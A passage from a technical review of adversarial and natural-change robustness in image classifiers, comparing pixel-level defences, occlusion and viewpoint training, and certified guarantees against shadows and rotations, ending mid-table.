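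Many of the mistakes involve backgrounds. The networks associated snow with shovels, wood with nails, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. In successive frames of a swimming alligator, the predicted label changed between unrelated things, including a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

The best score on ImageNet-A in the original study was 28.2%, from a vision transformer called DeiT-base. Much larger models have since overtaken it. In 2022, Google's vision-language model CoCa reached about 90% on ImageNet-A, roughly the estimated human level, and about 83% on ObjectNet. A high score on ImageNet-A shows that a model avoids most of the mistakes ResNet-50 made, but someone could still search millions of photographs for a new set that the newer model misclassifies.

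### Which explanation fits which failure

A lack of training examples explains errors on an upside-down bus very well. Alcorn and colleagues rendered their objects on a plain background, so misleading scenery can't have caused the errors, though the absence of the helpful scenery in a normal photograph may have contributed. Downsampling explains why a one-pixel shift can change the label. Missing examples don't explain this, because standard training already crops each photograph at many different positions. Downsampling may also be one reason a classifier fails at some angles but not at others between them.

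Reliance on local shape explains a classifier's errors on turned objects better than reliance on texture does. Tilting a bus changes the direction of every edge and corner but leaves its yellow paint the same.

Downsampling explains little about shadows, because the sign doesn't move. A lack of shadows in the training data can be only part of the cause, because the shadow attack still worked on most signs after Zhong and colleagues trained the networks on random shadows. Local shape is again a plausible cause, because a shadow's boundary adds a strong new edge across the digits, but none of these studies tested this directly. Overall brightness seems to matter less. Alcorn and colleagues repeated their random poses in bright, medium and dark light, and for the typical object nearly half of the 50 most common labels were the same in all three.

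Removing a cue is a milder test of a classifier than falsifying it, as tests with colour show. Burgert's basic ResNet-50 lost less than 8% of its accuracy when pictures were turned grey, while Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shift made another network mislabel nearly every picture. The networks and pictures were different, but a blue frog gives the classifier false evidence, as does a written label on an apple, whereas a grey frog only lacks a cue. Tests that only remove information therefore probably underestimate what an attacker can do.

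Non-robust features explain errors from added noise better than errors from natural changes. If they were the main cause of both, training against noise should reduce both. But on ImageNet-A, a ResNet-50 trained against noise had an accuracy of 1.68%, slightly worse than a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. Training on repainted pictures, which greatly reduces the measured reliance on texture, raised accuracy by only 0.13 points.

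### What more data and larger models have fixed

More data helps most where the problem is missing examples. Training on about ten times as many labelled pictures raised ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A from 2.17% to 11.41%. But the kind of data matters, since extra training on photographs of places lowered the score to 1.56%, and training on four fifths of ImageNet-A itself did not clearly improve the score on the rest.

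Larger networks also did better. ResNet-152, with three times as many layers as ResNet-50, scored 6.05%. Some design changes raised scores more than extra data or layers did. For example, a Res2Net with only 50 layers scored 14.59%.

Scale has been less effective against small shifts. The large ConvNeXt was about half as likely as the small one to change its label after a one-pixel shift. But OpenCLIP, which was trained on about two billion pictures, did slightly worse than the much older ResNet-50. AFC did better than all of them because of its design, although its accuracy on unshifted pictures was several points below the large ConvNeXt's.

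Training sets have kept growing. In *Xray-Visual Models*, Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models for Meta on more than 10 billion captioned pictures. The best image-only model reached 89.3% on ImageNet, and one also trained on billions of videos reached 88.1%. They report strong results on unfamiliar kinds of picture too, but say that existing models of this type lose a good deal of accuracy on real-world data.

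The strongest general models of 2026 still do worse on unfamiliar pictures. *AdaLoop* (2026) tested them on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, such as jigsaws, folding and counting points. GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6% of the standard puzzles and 80.6% of those that differed from them. Gemini 4 Argon's score fell from 87.6% to 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 71.3% to 48.7%. These puzzles are much harder than naming an object, so the same models may still label a tilted bus correctly.

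## What pixel-level defences leave uncovered

Most defences against adversarial examples assume that the attacker adds noise to the image file and keeps the change to the pixels within a fixed limit. Some train the network on images with adversarial noise, some average its predictions over copies of the image with random noise added, and some filter the image before it reaches the network. Casting a shadow on an object or rotating it usually changes the pixels by far more than the limit, so these defences aren't designed to cover such changes, although they sometimes help anyway.

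### Training on the worst noise

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights w, the numbers it learns, until the loss on the training pictures is small. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, aims for a small loss on the worst version of each picture that an attacker could make within the budget:

min_w E_{(x,y)} [ max_{‖δ‖p ≤ ε} L_w(x + δ, y) ].

E is the average over the training pictures x and their labels y, and L_w is the loss of a network with weights w. The attacker looks for the noise δ that maximises the loss inside the brackets, and the defender looks for weights that minimise the average of that worst-case loss.

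Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so training approximates it. For each batch of pictures, projected gradient descent takes a few steps towards noise that raises the loss, and the training program then adjusts the weights to lower it on the noisy pictures. Every batch needs a new search because the weights have changed. With seven search steps, training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

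The defender has to choose the norm and the budget before training starts, and the protection may not extend even to slightly stronger noise. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) notes that a digit classifier trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 has very little robustness to noise of size 0.4. Adversarial training also gives no proof of robustness. Researchers measure accuracy under the strongest attacks they know, and a better attack might lower it.

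### Averaging over random noise

Randomised smoothing does come with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g from it. g returns the label that f gives most often when a program adds random noise η to the picture:

g(x) = argmax_c P( f(x + η) = c ), with η ∼ N(0, σ²I).

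The noise is Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ for every pixel value. The argmax_c picks the label c with the highest probability. In practice, the program classifies many noisy copies of the picture (such as 1,000) and counts the labels.

Suppose that f gives the most common label with probability at least pA, and any other label with probability at most pB. Then no change to the picture with an ℓ2 size below

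R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter g's label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.99 becomes 2.33 and 0.01 becomes −2.33.

The proof compares the noisy copies of x with those of x + δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the two sets overlap heavily, so f's outputs on them can't differ much on average. At worst, the change lowers the probability of the most common label to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) and raises that of the second most common label to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). These two values become equal when ‖δ‖₂ reaches R.

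The guarantee holds however the attacker finds δ, and it requires no knowledge of f's internals. More noise (a larger σ) allows a larger radius, but f then has to classify noisier pictures. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) smoothed a traffic sign classifier, which labelled 98.2% of unaltered signs correctly with σ at 0.25 and 88.2% with σ at 1.

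### Filtering the picture first

A filter is meant to remove the attacker's noise before classification. Recent filters use a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noisy pictures into clean ones step by step. The filter first adds random noise to the picture to mask the attacker's pattern, and the diffusion model then removes both. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that the amount of added noise is critical, because too little leaves the attacker's pattern in place and too much erases the picture's content.

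*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced a filter of this kind called DiffPure. In experiments, it did much better than earlier defences, even against attacks designed to defeat it and against one that warps the picture slightly instead of adding noise, but these results don't guarantee protection. DiffPure is also too slow for real-time use. It can't defend against corrupted colours because diffusion models are sensitive to colour, so an attacker using a coloured lamp or a hue shift would probably get past it.

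A filter trained on ordinary photographs is unlikely to remove a shadow or a leaf, since those photographs contain plenty of both. Adding enough random noise to hide the edge of a shadow would probably also hide the digits on a sign.

### How far a shadow exceeds the budget

The shadows that Zhong and colleagues measured multiplied lightness by k = 0.43 on average. Such a shadow lowers a white pixel's lightness from 100 to 43, and each of its red, green and blue values from 255 to about 102. That drop of about 153 is roughly 19 times an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Darker surfaces change less, but a mid-grey pixel still goes from 128 to about 55, roughly 9 times the budget.

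For the ℓ2 size, suppose that the shadow covers 5% of a colour image 224 pixels high and wide, and that this part of the image is white. The shadow then changes about 2,509 pixels, or 7,526 values, each by 0.60 on the scale from 0 to 1. Its ℓ2 size is

0.60 × √7,526 ≈ 52.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, randomised smoothing certifies a radius of

R = (0.5/2) × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16.

The shadow is about 45 times too large for the certificate to cover. The certificate would cover a shadow on one white pixel, which has an ℓ2 size of 1.04, but not on two. Covering the whole shadow at the same probabilities would require a σ of about 22, which means noise with a standard deviation 22 times the range from black to white.

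If the shadow changes the label, the guarantee still holds, because it covers only changes smaller than the certified radius of 1.16. A certificate therefore doesn't show that the classifier can cope with shadows. Beyond that radius, the classifier may be right or wrong, and the only way to find out is to test it.

### Stickers and glasses

Wu and colleagues tested adversarial training and smoothing against the eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues and the stop sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, both described earlier. The attacks were white-box and untargeted. The team added the patterns to image files instead of printing them, which made the test harder for the defences because the attacker didn't have to allow for printing errors or a moving camera.

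The face classifier distinguished ten people and was 98.9% accurate without an attack. The best version trained against ℓ∞ noise, with a budget of 8/255, scored under 70% on unaltered faces and under 40% against strong versions of the glasses. Smoothing did worse, with accuracy below 20% even against fairly weak versions of the glasses and often close to zero against strong ones.

Wu and colleagues then kept the method of adversarial training but changed the attack it trains on. In their version, the attacker may cover a small rectangle of the picture with any colours at all. The search has two stages:

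1. A program places a plain grey rectangle at many positions across the picture and keeps the position with the highest loss.
2. Projected gradient descent fills the rectangle at that position with harmful colours.

A faster version uses the gradient to shortlist the positions where the network is most sensitive, and tries the rectangle only there. For traffic signs, the rectangle measured 7 by 7 pixels, about 5% of the picture.

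The table shows the accuracy of the best version of each defence on 40 stop signs with stickers, using the LISA-CNN design. More steps mean a stronger attack.

| Defence | All signs, no stickers | Stop signs, no stickers | Stickers, 10 steps | Stickers, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 100% | 42.5% | 25% |
| ℓ∞ training, budget raised in stages to 16/255 | 97.0% | 97.5% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
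| Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 98.2% | 100% | 70% | 62.5% |
| Occlusion training, full search | 92.5% | 100% | 92% | 90.5% |
| Occlusion training, faster search | 95.8% | 100% | 85% | 84% |

The pixel-level defences helped. Smoothing more than doubled accuracy against the strongest stickers, but the classifier still misread more than a third of the stop signs. With only 40 signs, small differences between rows mean little, but the gap between occlusion training and the rest is large.

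When Wu and colleagues added noise of 8/255 to the signs, the ℓ∞-trained network in the table was 86.8% accurate, while the undefended network was 24.7% accurate. The training had therefore worked against this kind of noise, and the network misread the stop signs because stickers were a different kind of change from the one it was trained on.

Occlusion training also worked much better than the other defences against the eyeglass frames and against patches of printed colours placed at random on a face. The table shows accuracy for patches of three sizes.

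| Defence | Patch covers 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 41.2% | 9.8% |
| ℓ∞ training, up to 16/255 | 48.3% | 34.4% | 23.5% |
| Smoothing, σ = 1 | 62.0% | 36.3% | 24.7% |
| Occlusion training | 98.7% | 97.8% | 81.2% |

Against small patches, the networks defended against pixel noise did worse than the one with no defence. Even with occlusion training, accuracy fell to 24% when the patch covered a quarter of the image. A patch that large might also make the face hard for people to recognise. Wu and colleagues say that even some of the training rectangles, which covered about 10% of the picture, might do this.

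Training against occlusion likewise gives little protection against added noise. After this training, the face classifier was only about 1% accurate against noise of 4/255, no better than the undefended one. The sign classifier gained some accuracy against weak noise but almost none against noise of 16/255.

Occlusion training may well help against a leaf or a lump of snow, because the first stage of its search closely resembles the one Etim and Szefer used to place leaves. Wu and colleagues found that it also worked against computed patterns shaped like triangles and hearts, so the shape of the covering seems to matter little. But they didn't test natural objects, shadows or rotations. The method relies on most of the picture staying the same, which it doesn't when the camera moves or the light changes.

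### Attacks the defender did not train for

Defenders rarely know which attack they will face. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark to measure how well defences carry over to unfamiliar attacks. Its attacks include simulated fog and snow, smooth warping, striped noise, changes to a compressed version of the image, and noise limited by the ℓ1 norm. For each attack, an optimiser picks the most harmful settings, such as the brightness of the snowflakes.

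Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the benchmark compares each network's accuracy with the best that adversarial training against the same attack can achieve. The score for attack A is

100 × Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ) / Σₖ Best(A, εₖ),

added up over six strengths εₖ. A score of 100 means that the network does as well as one trained for that attack. The table shows scores for ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes.

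| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Score, ℓ∞ noise | Average score, six unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, budget 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, budget 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, budget 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, budget 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, budget 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training against noise helped with unfamiliar attacks. Training against ℓ2 noise helped most and improved the score against every attack except fog. As the ℓ∞ training budget grew from 4/255 to 16/255, the score against ℓ∞ noise kept rising but the average for unfamiliar attacks fell, so a developer who tested only with ℓ∞ noise would have chosen a network that was worse against unfamiliar attacks. Training against both kinds of noise at once took twice the computation and raised the best average by only 0.2 points.

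Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later expanded the 2019 paper to cover eight main attacks and all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The new attacks include Kaleidoscope, which lays coloured polygons over the picture. The averages in this table are plain accuracies, not scores relative to the best defence.

| Network and training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ noise, 4/255 | Snow | Warping | Kaleidoscope | Average of eight |
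|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ | 54.5% | 38.9% | 15.6% | 11.8% | 0.7% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 15.4% | 11.9% | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞ | 76.1% | 58.0% | 30.2% | 23.8% | 2.5% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 39.1% | 16.1% | 19.2% |

The best noise-trained ResNet-50 still misclassified about six in seven of the attacked pictures, and the training lowered its accuracy on unaltered ones by 20 points. ConvNeXt-V2, a much newer and larger network, had no resistance to noise, yet it did better on average than either noise-trained ResNet-50. DINOv2 had the highest average in the study, 27.7%, without adversarial training. Resistance to noise and resistance to other changes therefore overlap, but a network can have much of one and little of the other.

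These attacks also give the attacker much more control than real weather would, since nobody can set the brightness of each real snowflake. Kaufmann and colleagues found that networks respond to the optimised attacks much as they do to ℓp noise, while random versions of the same effects behave more like accidental corruption. Noise training may help mainly because the optimised snow acts partly like noise. This would fit the results of Engstrom and colleagues, whose noise-trained networks did badly against an attacker who could set only three numbers. It doesn't explain why noise training barely helped against Kaleidoscope, which also allows some fine control.

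Training a network on one unfamiliar attack can also leave it vulnerable to others. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports results for a network trained on images with snow optimised to mislead it. The network was 92.0% accurate against that snow, but only 2.6% against recolouring and 0.05% against ℓ2 noise. Adding a regularisation term to the training raised accuracy against ℓ2 noise to 26.3% but lowered accuracy against snow to 79.6%.

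Accidental corruption is a much easier test than a deliberate attack, because no attacker picks the worst case for each picture. According to *Generalist++* (2025), an adversarially trained ResNet-18 was 75.2% accurate on CIFAR-10 pictures with the most severe level of common corruptions, but this figure can't be compared with the ones above.

### Noise-trained CLIP

The tests above used simulated changes. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on pictures that include real photographs. Six were "robust" versions of CLIP, further trained on images with added noise. The classification tests included ImageNet-A (the collection of unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified) and 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading labels physically attached.

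Robust CLIP was 34.2% accurate on ImageNet-A and 31.6% accurate on the photographs with written labels, worse than ordinary CLIP on both. The two kinds of model were about equally accurate on standard ImageNet pictures. Maps of the image areas that most influenced the answer were smoother for robust CLIP, but the written words still had a strong effect.

This result is more direct evidence about natural changes than the snow and warping attacks. However, the study compares families of models with several members each, so other differences between the families may explain part of the gap. The result also agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues' earlier finding that noise training slightly lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A. SigLIP2, a newer family of models trained on image–text pairs, did best overall. Jia and colleagues suggest that more varied training data may be the reason.

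Training on more data hasn't removed the problem. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) used black-box attacks that had to preserve a picture's meaning, rather than stay within a limit on pixel changes, to test models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Even the best models made mistakes that people easily avoided.

### Ignoring changes that matter

Raising the budget to cover shadows can backfire, as Tramèr and colleagues show. In one of their examples, replacing the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple changed the picture by an ℓ2 distance of 19. The shadow calculated above has a size of 52, so a classifier that ignored every change up to that size would still answer "goldfinch" when the picture showed a pineapple.

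They call this kind of error an invariance-based adversarial example. If O(x) is the label that people give to picture x, an attacker looks for a picture x* such that

f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x), and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

An ordinary adversarial example makes a classifier change its answer when the correct answer has stayed the same. A classifier can also make the opposite error, keeping its old answer after a change to the object has made that answer wrong. For example, it might still classify a speed limit sign as "30" after a road crew has repainted it as "80".

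When a harmless change is larger than a harmful one, no single budget works. A better measure of distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as classification. Anyone who had such a measure could label a new picture correctly by finding the closest labelled example.

One study used MNIST, where networks can withstand large amounts of noise, to test whether changes within a fixed budget could make people read a digit as a different one. For each digit, a program found a similar image of a different digit, turned or shifted it slightly to line the two up, and changed the original towards it within the budget. The researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, they agreed on a new label for 37% of the digits altered by the program and 88% of those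 altered by hand.

One network had a proof that it would classify at least 87% of the test digits correctly under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by the program, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its output matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. These results don't contradict the proof, because the network kept the original labels even when the changes had turned one digit into another.

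Noise training made networks more likely to miss real changes to a digit. Among the digits that people had relabelled after a change of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new label for 33%, while a network trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 agreed for none. These percentages come from a small number of digits, but the pattern held across networks with different budgets, even those below 0.1.

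Networks defended against pixel noise can still score well on ordinary MNIST test digits because the digits are centred and upright, so crude features can predict the label. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, even with noise of 0.4, but people don't recognise an 8 that way. Training on digits that were turned and shifted as well as noisy made such shortcuts less useful. The networks then agreed with people more often, though with large noise budgets they still did worse than an undefended network.

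The evidence for photographs is weaker. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same conflict there, but say it isn't visible yet because nobody can train ImageNet classifiers to resist large amounts of noise. They cite earlier work in which changes of 32/255 were enough to turn one kind of CIFAR-10 object into another. That is four times the usual budget of 8/255, but a shadow on a white surface needs 19 times that budget.

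## Defences designed for natural changes

A harmless shadow can change an image's pixels more than swapping one object for another does, so a defence against natural changes needs a limit based on something other than the size of the pixel change. One approach is to train the classifier on the expected change, or on every change that people would barely notice. Another is to prove that no angle or brightness within a range can alter the label. A defender can also give the classifier more information, such as an outline of a sign, an old photograph of it or a description in words. Evaluating any of these defences involves checking whether it helps against changes its designers didn't plan for, whether anyone has attacked it knowing how it works, and how much it reduces accuracy or adds computing time.

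### Training on bad viewpoints

Engstrom and colleagues could train on the worst of ten random rotations because rotating a flat picture takes almost no time. Bad viewpoints of a solid object are much slower to find. ViewFool needs about eight hours per object on one graphics processor, and adversarial training has to keep searching as the network changes. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* introduced a faster method, called VIAT. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, extended the work. VIAT looks for network weights w that solve

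min_w Σᵢ max_{pᵢ} ( E_{v∼pᵢ} [ L_w(Rᵢ(v), yᵢ) ] + λ · H(pᵢ) ).

Rᵢ(v) is the picture of object i from viewpoint v, and yᵢ is its label. The part after max is ViewFool's objective. Maximising it gives a distribution pᵢ of viewpoints that are harmful on average and well spread out. The network then trains on pictures from those viewpoints.

ViewFool's distribution has one peak, but an object often has several separate regions of bad viewpoints, and a network trained on one region can stay weak in the others. So VIAT uses a mixture with 15 peaks. Its search takes about three minutes per object with a faster kind of NeRF, and each round of training updates the viewpoints for only some objects. Half of the training pictures use viewpoints found for another object of the same class, since one sofa's bad viewpoints are much like another's.

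The team trained classifiers on 900 computer-modelled objects from 100 ImageNet classes, mixed with ordinary photographs, and kept another 100 objects for testing. The table compares VIAT with ordinary training and with training that adds pictures from common or random viewpoints.

| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, bad viewpoints | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, bad viewpoints |
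|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| Common viewpoints added | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
| Random viewpoints added | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| VIAT | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

VIAT barely reduces accuracy on ordinary photographs. It also helped with objects the networks had not seen in training, whereas the training Alcorn and colleagues tried helped mainly with familiar objects. Accuracy was about the same on viewpoints found by ViewFool's search as on those found by VIAT's own, but the two searches are closely related, so this is little evidence of how VIAT would perform against an attacker using a different method.

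The gains were much smaller on real photographs. On videos of five kinds of real object, VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy by an average of 2.3 points, with gains ranging from 0.5 points for shoes to 5.5 for cameras. On ObjectNet, whose photographers deliberately turned household objects, accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4%. These collections don't contain the worst viewpoint of each object, so large gains were unlikely. But the networks may also have learned more about computer-modelled objects than about how turning an object generally changes its appearance.

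Ruan and colleagues also report that VIAT raised the accuracy of Swin-B, a transformer, from 24% to 79% on ImageNet-V+, their own set of 100,000 bad viewpoints. The 79% is inflated, because nine tenths of the 1,000 objects in the set were also in VIAT's training data. The best vision-language model they tested, a version of BLIP-2, scored 57.9% without VIAT.

### Training on changes people barely notice

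VIAT covers only viewpoint. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to cover every change that looks small to a person. They measured the difference between two pictures with LPIPS, a distance computed by a neural network:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

Here φ(x) lists the activations from all the network's layers, rescaled so that large layers don't dominate. If someone warps a picture slightly, many pixel values change a lot, but the activations stay similar. Perceptual adversarial training is ordinary adversarial training with this distance in place of the pixel norm:

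min_w E_{(x,y)} [ max_{d(x̃, x) ≤ ε} L_w(x̃, y) ].

To check whether LPIPS distance matches human judgement, the team showed people pairs of pictures, one second each, and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who answered "different".

The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes. The last column shows the share of pictures that the network classified correctly under all five attacks.

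| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ noise | ℓ2 noise | Compression | Warping | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ noise | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| ℓ2 noise | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Recolouring | 90.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

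Perceptual training used none of these five attacks, yet it did far better than the other methods against all of them together. Training on recolouring helped only against recolouring. On CIFAR-10, perceptual training also beat training on every known attack at once, and took a quarter of the time. However, it lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures by 16.5 points.

Laidlaw and colleagues also attacked their own defence by searching for the most harmful change within the LPIPS limit. Accuracy fell to 2.4% on the ImageNet pictures and to 9.8% for the best CIFAR-10 network. The training therefore protects against several familiar attacks but not against the most harmful changes it was meant to cover.

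The method also leaves out most natural changes, because it is designed for changes that people can hardly see. Laidlaw and colleagues exclude visible patches, and a leaf, a dark shadow or a turned bus is just as visible. Raising the distance limit to include such changes would run into the difficulty that Tramèr and colleagues described, since a distance that stayed small for every harmless change but for no harmful one would already solve the classification problem.

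### Smoothing over brightness instead of pixels

Random changes of brightness within 40% either way cut the accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet classifier from 74.4% to 21.8%, according to Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*. They developed a form of randomised smoothing that can guarantee the label against such changes. It adds the random noise to the transformation parameters instead of to each pixel:

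g(x) = argmax_c P( f(T(x; η)) = c ), with η ∼ N(0, σ²I).

For brightness, T adds the same number to every pixel value. The program makes many copies of the picture, changes the brightness of each by a random amount η, and returns the most common label. If an attacker has already brightened the picture by α, the total change to each copy is α + η. These values have the same spread as η, but their centre is α instead of 0. The proof for pixel noise covers this kind of shift, so it applies here with the same formula for the radius R. No brightness change smaller than R can alter the label.

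R is now an amount of brightness, not a distance between pictures. With σ = 0.1, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is about 0.23, so the guarantee covers adding up to 0.23 to every value on the scale from 0 to 1. In a colour picture 224 pixels high and wide, a change of 0.23 to every value has an ℓ2 size of about 90. The pixel certificate calculated earlier had a radius of 1.16, which would cover a brightness change of only 0.003, less than one step of 1/255.

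The proof works directly only if making two changes in a row is the same as making one change with the parameters added together:

T(T(x; α); β) = T(x; α + β).

Brightness changes have this property as long as pixel values aren't cut off at 0 or 1. Gaussian blur also has it if the parameter is the squared radius of the blur. Sideways shifts have it when the program fills the gap with mirrored pixels, but not when it fills the gap with black. In that case, the program can try every whole-pixel shift because the number of possible shifts is limited.

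Contrast and brightness together are slightly harder. If T(x; k, b) = eᵏ(x + b), then applying (k₁, b₁) and afterwards (k₂, b₂) gives

e^{k₁+k₂} (x + b₁ + e^{−k₁} b₂).

Two successive changes of contrast and brightness combine into a single change, but the first contrast setting rescales the second brightness setting. Li and colleagues correct for this with an extra step in the proof.

### Why rotation needs an error bound

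Rotation doesn't add up even in this looser sense, because the program blends neighbouring pixel values each time it turns a picture. Turning a picture by 15° twice blends them twice, and the result differs slightly from turning it by 30° once. Li and colleagues get round this by combining rotation with ordinary pixel smoothing:

1. The program turns the picture to many sampled angles α₁, …, α_N across the range.
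2. At each angle, it uses pixel smoothing to find a radius R within which no change to the pixels can alter the label.
3. It proves that every angle between the samples gives a picture within that radius of a sampled one, so that

max_α min_i ‖T(x; α) − T(x; αᵢ)‖₂ < R.

A 30° turn changes the pixels too much for a pixel certificate to cover, but a tiny turn doesn't, so many small certificates placed side by side can cover the whole range of angles. The program can't check infinitely many angles, so it relies on a limit on how fast the pixel values can change with the angle.

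With this method, Li and colleagues certified the correct label for 30.4% of ImageNet pictures under any rotation of up to 30° either way. They believe it was the first meaningful guarantee of this kind on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues' best ImageNet network scored 56% against rotations and shifts, but they tested only some of the possible changes, so a finer search might lower that score. The 30.4% covers every angle in the range, with a small chance of error because smoothing estimates its probabilities from random samples.

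### Guarantees without random sampling

A tool called DeepG avoids that chance of error. For each pixel and a narrow range of angles, it finds two straight lines that the pixel's value p(θ) always stays between:

a·θ + b ≤ p(θ) ≤ a′·θ + b′.

DeepG first fits the lines to a sample of angles, then moves them far enough apart that they also hold for every angle between the samples. A second program follows these limits through the network and works out the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible score for every other label. If the correct label's lowest score is still above the highest score of every other label, no angle in the range can change the answer.

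DeepG is very slow. In *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026), a team from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA presented Super-DeepG, which replaces DeepG's repeated searches with formulas that a graphics processor can compute for all pixels at once. The table shows their results on the first 100 test pictures of each collection. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

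| Pictures | Rotation, either way | Certified | DeepG, time per picture | Super-DeepG, time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30° | 98% | 211 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 10° | 65% | 2,390 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| TinyImageNet | 5° | 18% | too large to run | 3.7 seconds |

Some of Super-DeepG's speed advantage comes from the hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. Its certified share is close to the best possible on the small pictures, because the networks correctly classified only 98% of upright MNIST digits and 74% of upright CIFAR-10 photographs. TinyImageNet is much harder, even with a range of only 5°. On the CIFAR-10 network, a faster method called FGV never certified more than 23%, however finely it divided the range. But FGV does about as well as Super-DeepG on networks trained specially for it, and on MNIST it is far faster.

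*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) uses an image generator to represent the altered digits. This narrowed the gap between each pixel's upper and lower limits by about 40% compared with DeepG.

Knowing how a certificate works doesn't help an attacker who stays within its range. But a guarantee for rotations of up to 10° doesn't cover a rotation of 11° or a shadow. Rotation guarantees also don't cover turning the object itself, because they apply only to turning a flat picture.

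Ruan and colleagues extended parameter smoothing to solid objects with ViewRS, which adds random noise to the camera's position and angle. Training with VIAT raised ResNet-50's certified accuracy from 41% to 77% and ViT-B/16's from 78% to 94%. The average certified radius for ResNet-50 rose from 0.105 to 0.150. A radius of 0.1 covers rotations of up to 18° about one axis, and 3° and 7° about the other two. ViewRS has to render an object from nearby viewpoints to classify it, which requires a NeRF of that object. It is therefore useful for measuring a network's robustness, but it can't protect a self-driving car that encounters an object it has no NeRF of.

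### Giving the classifier a map without the shadow

None of these certificates applies to a shadow that covers part of a sign. Wang, Mayor and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All*, built a defence for that case using adaptive thresholding, an old technique for reading text on unevenly lit paper. Their program turns each pixel white if it is brighter than a weighted average of the 3 by 3 block around it, and black otherwise.

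Suppose a shadow multiplies the brightness of the whole block by k. Then k·s > k·t exactly when s > t, so the black-and-white map stays the same. It changes only along the edge of the shadow, where a block is only partly lit. The defence gives this map to the classifier as a fourth channel, alongside red, green and blue. A second version uses a map of the edges in the picture. Both versions also train the classifier on random shadows, as Zhong and colleagues did, and on slightly rotated, slanted and shifted copies of the pictures.

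The table shows the share of German signs on which the shadow attack failed. A lower k means a darker shadow.

| Defence | k = 0.20 | k = 0.43 | k = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 9.5% | 33.3% |
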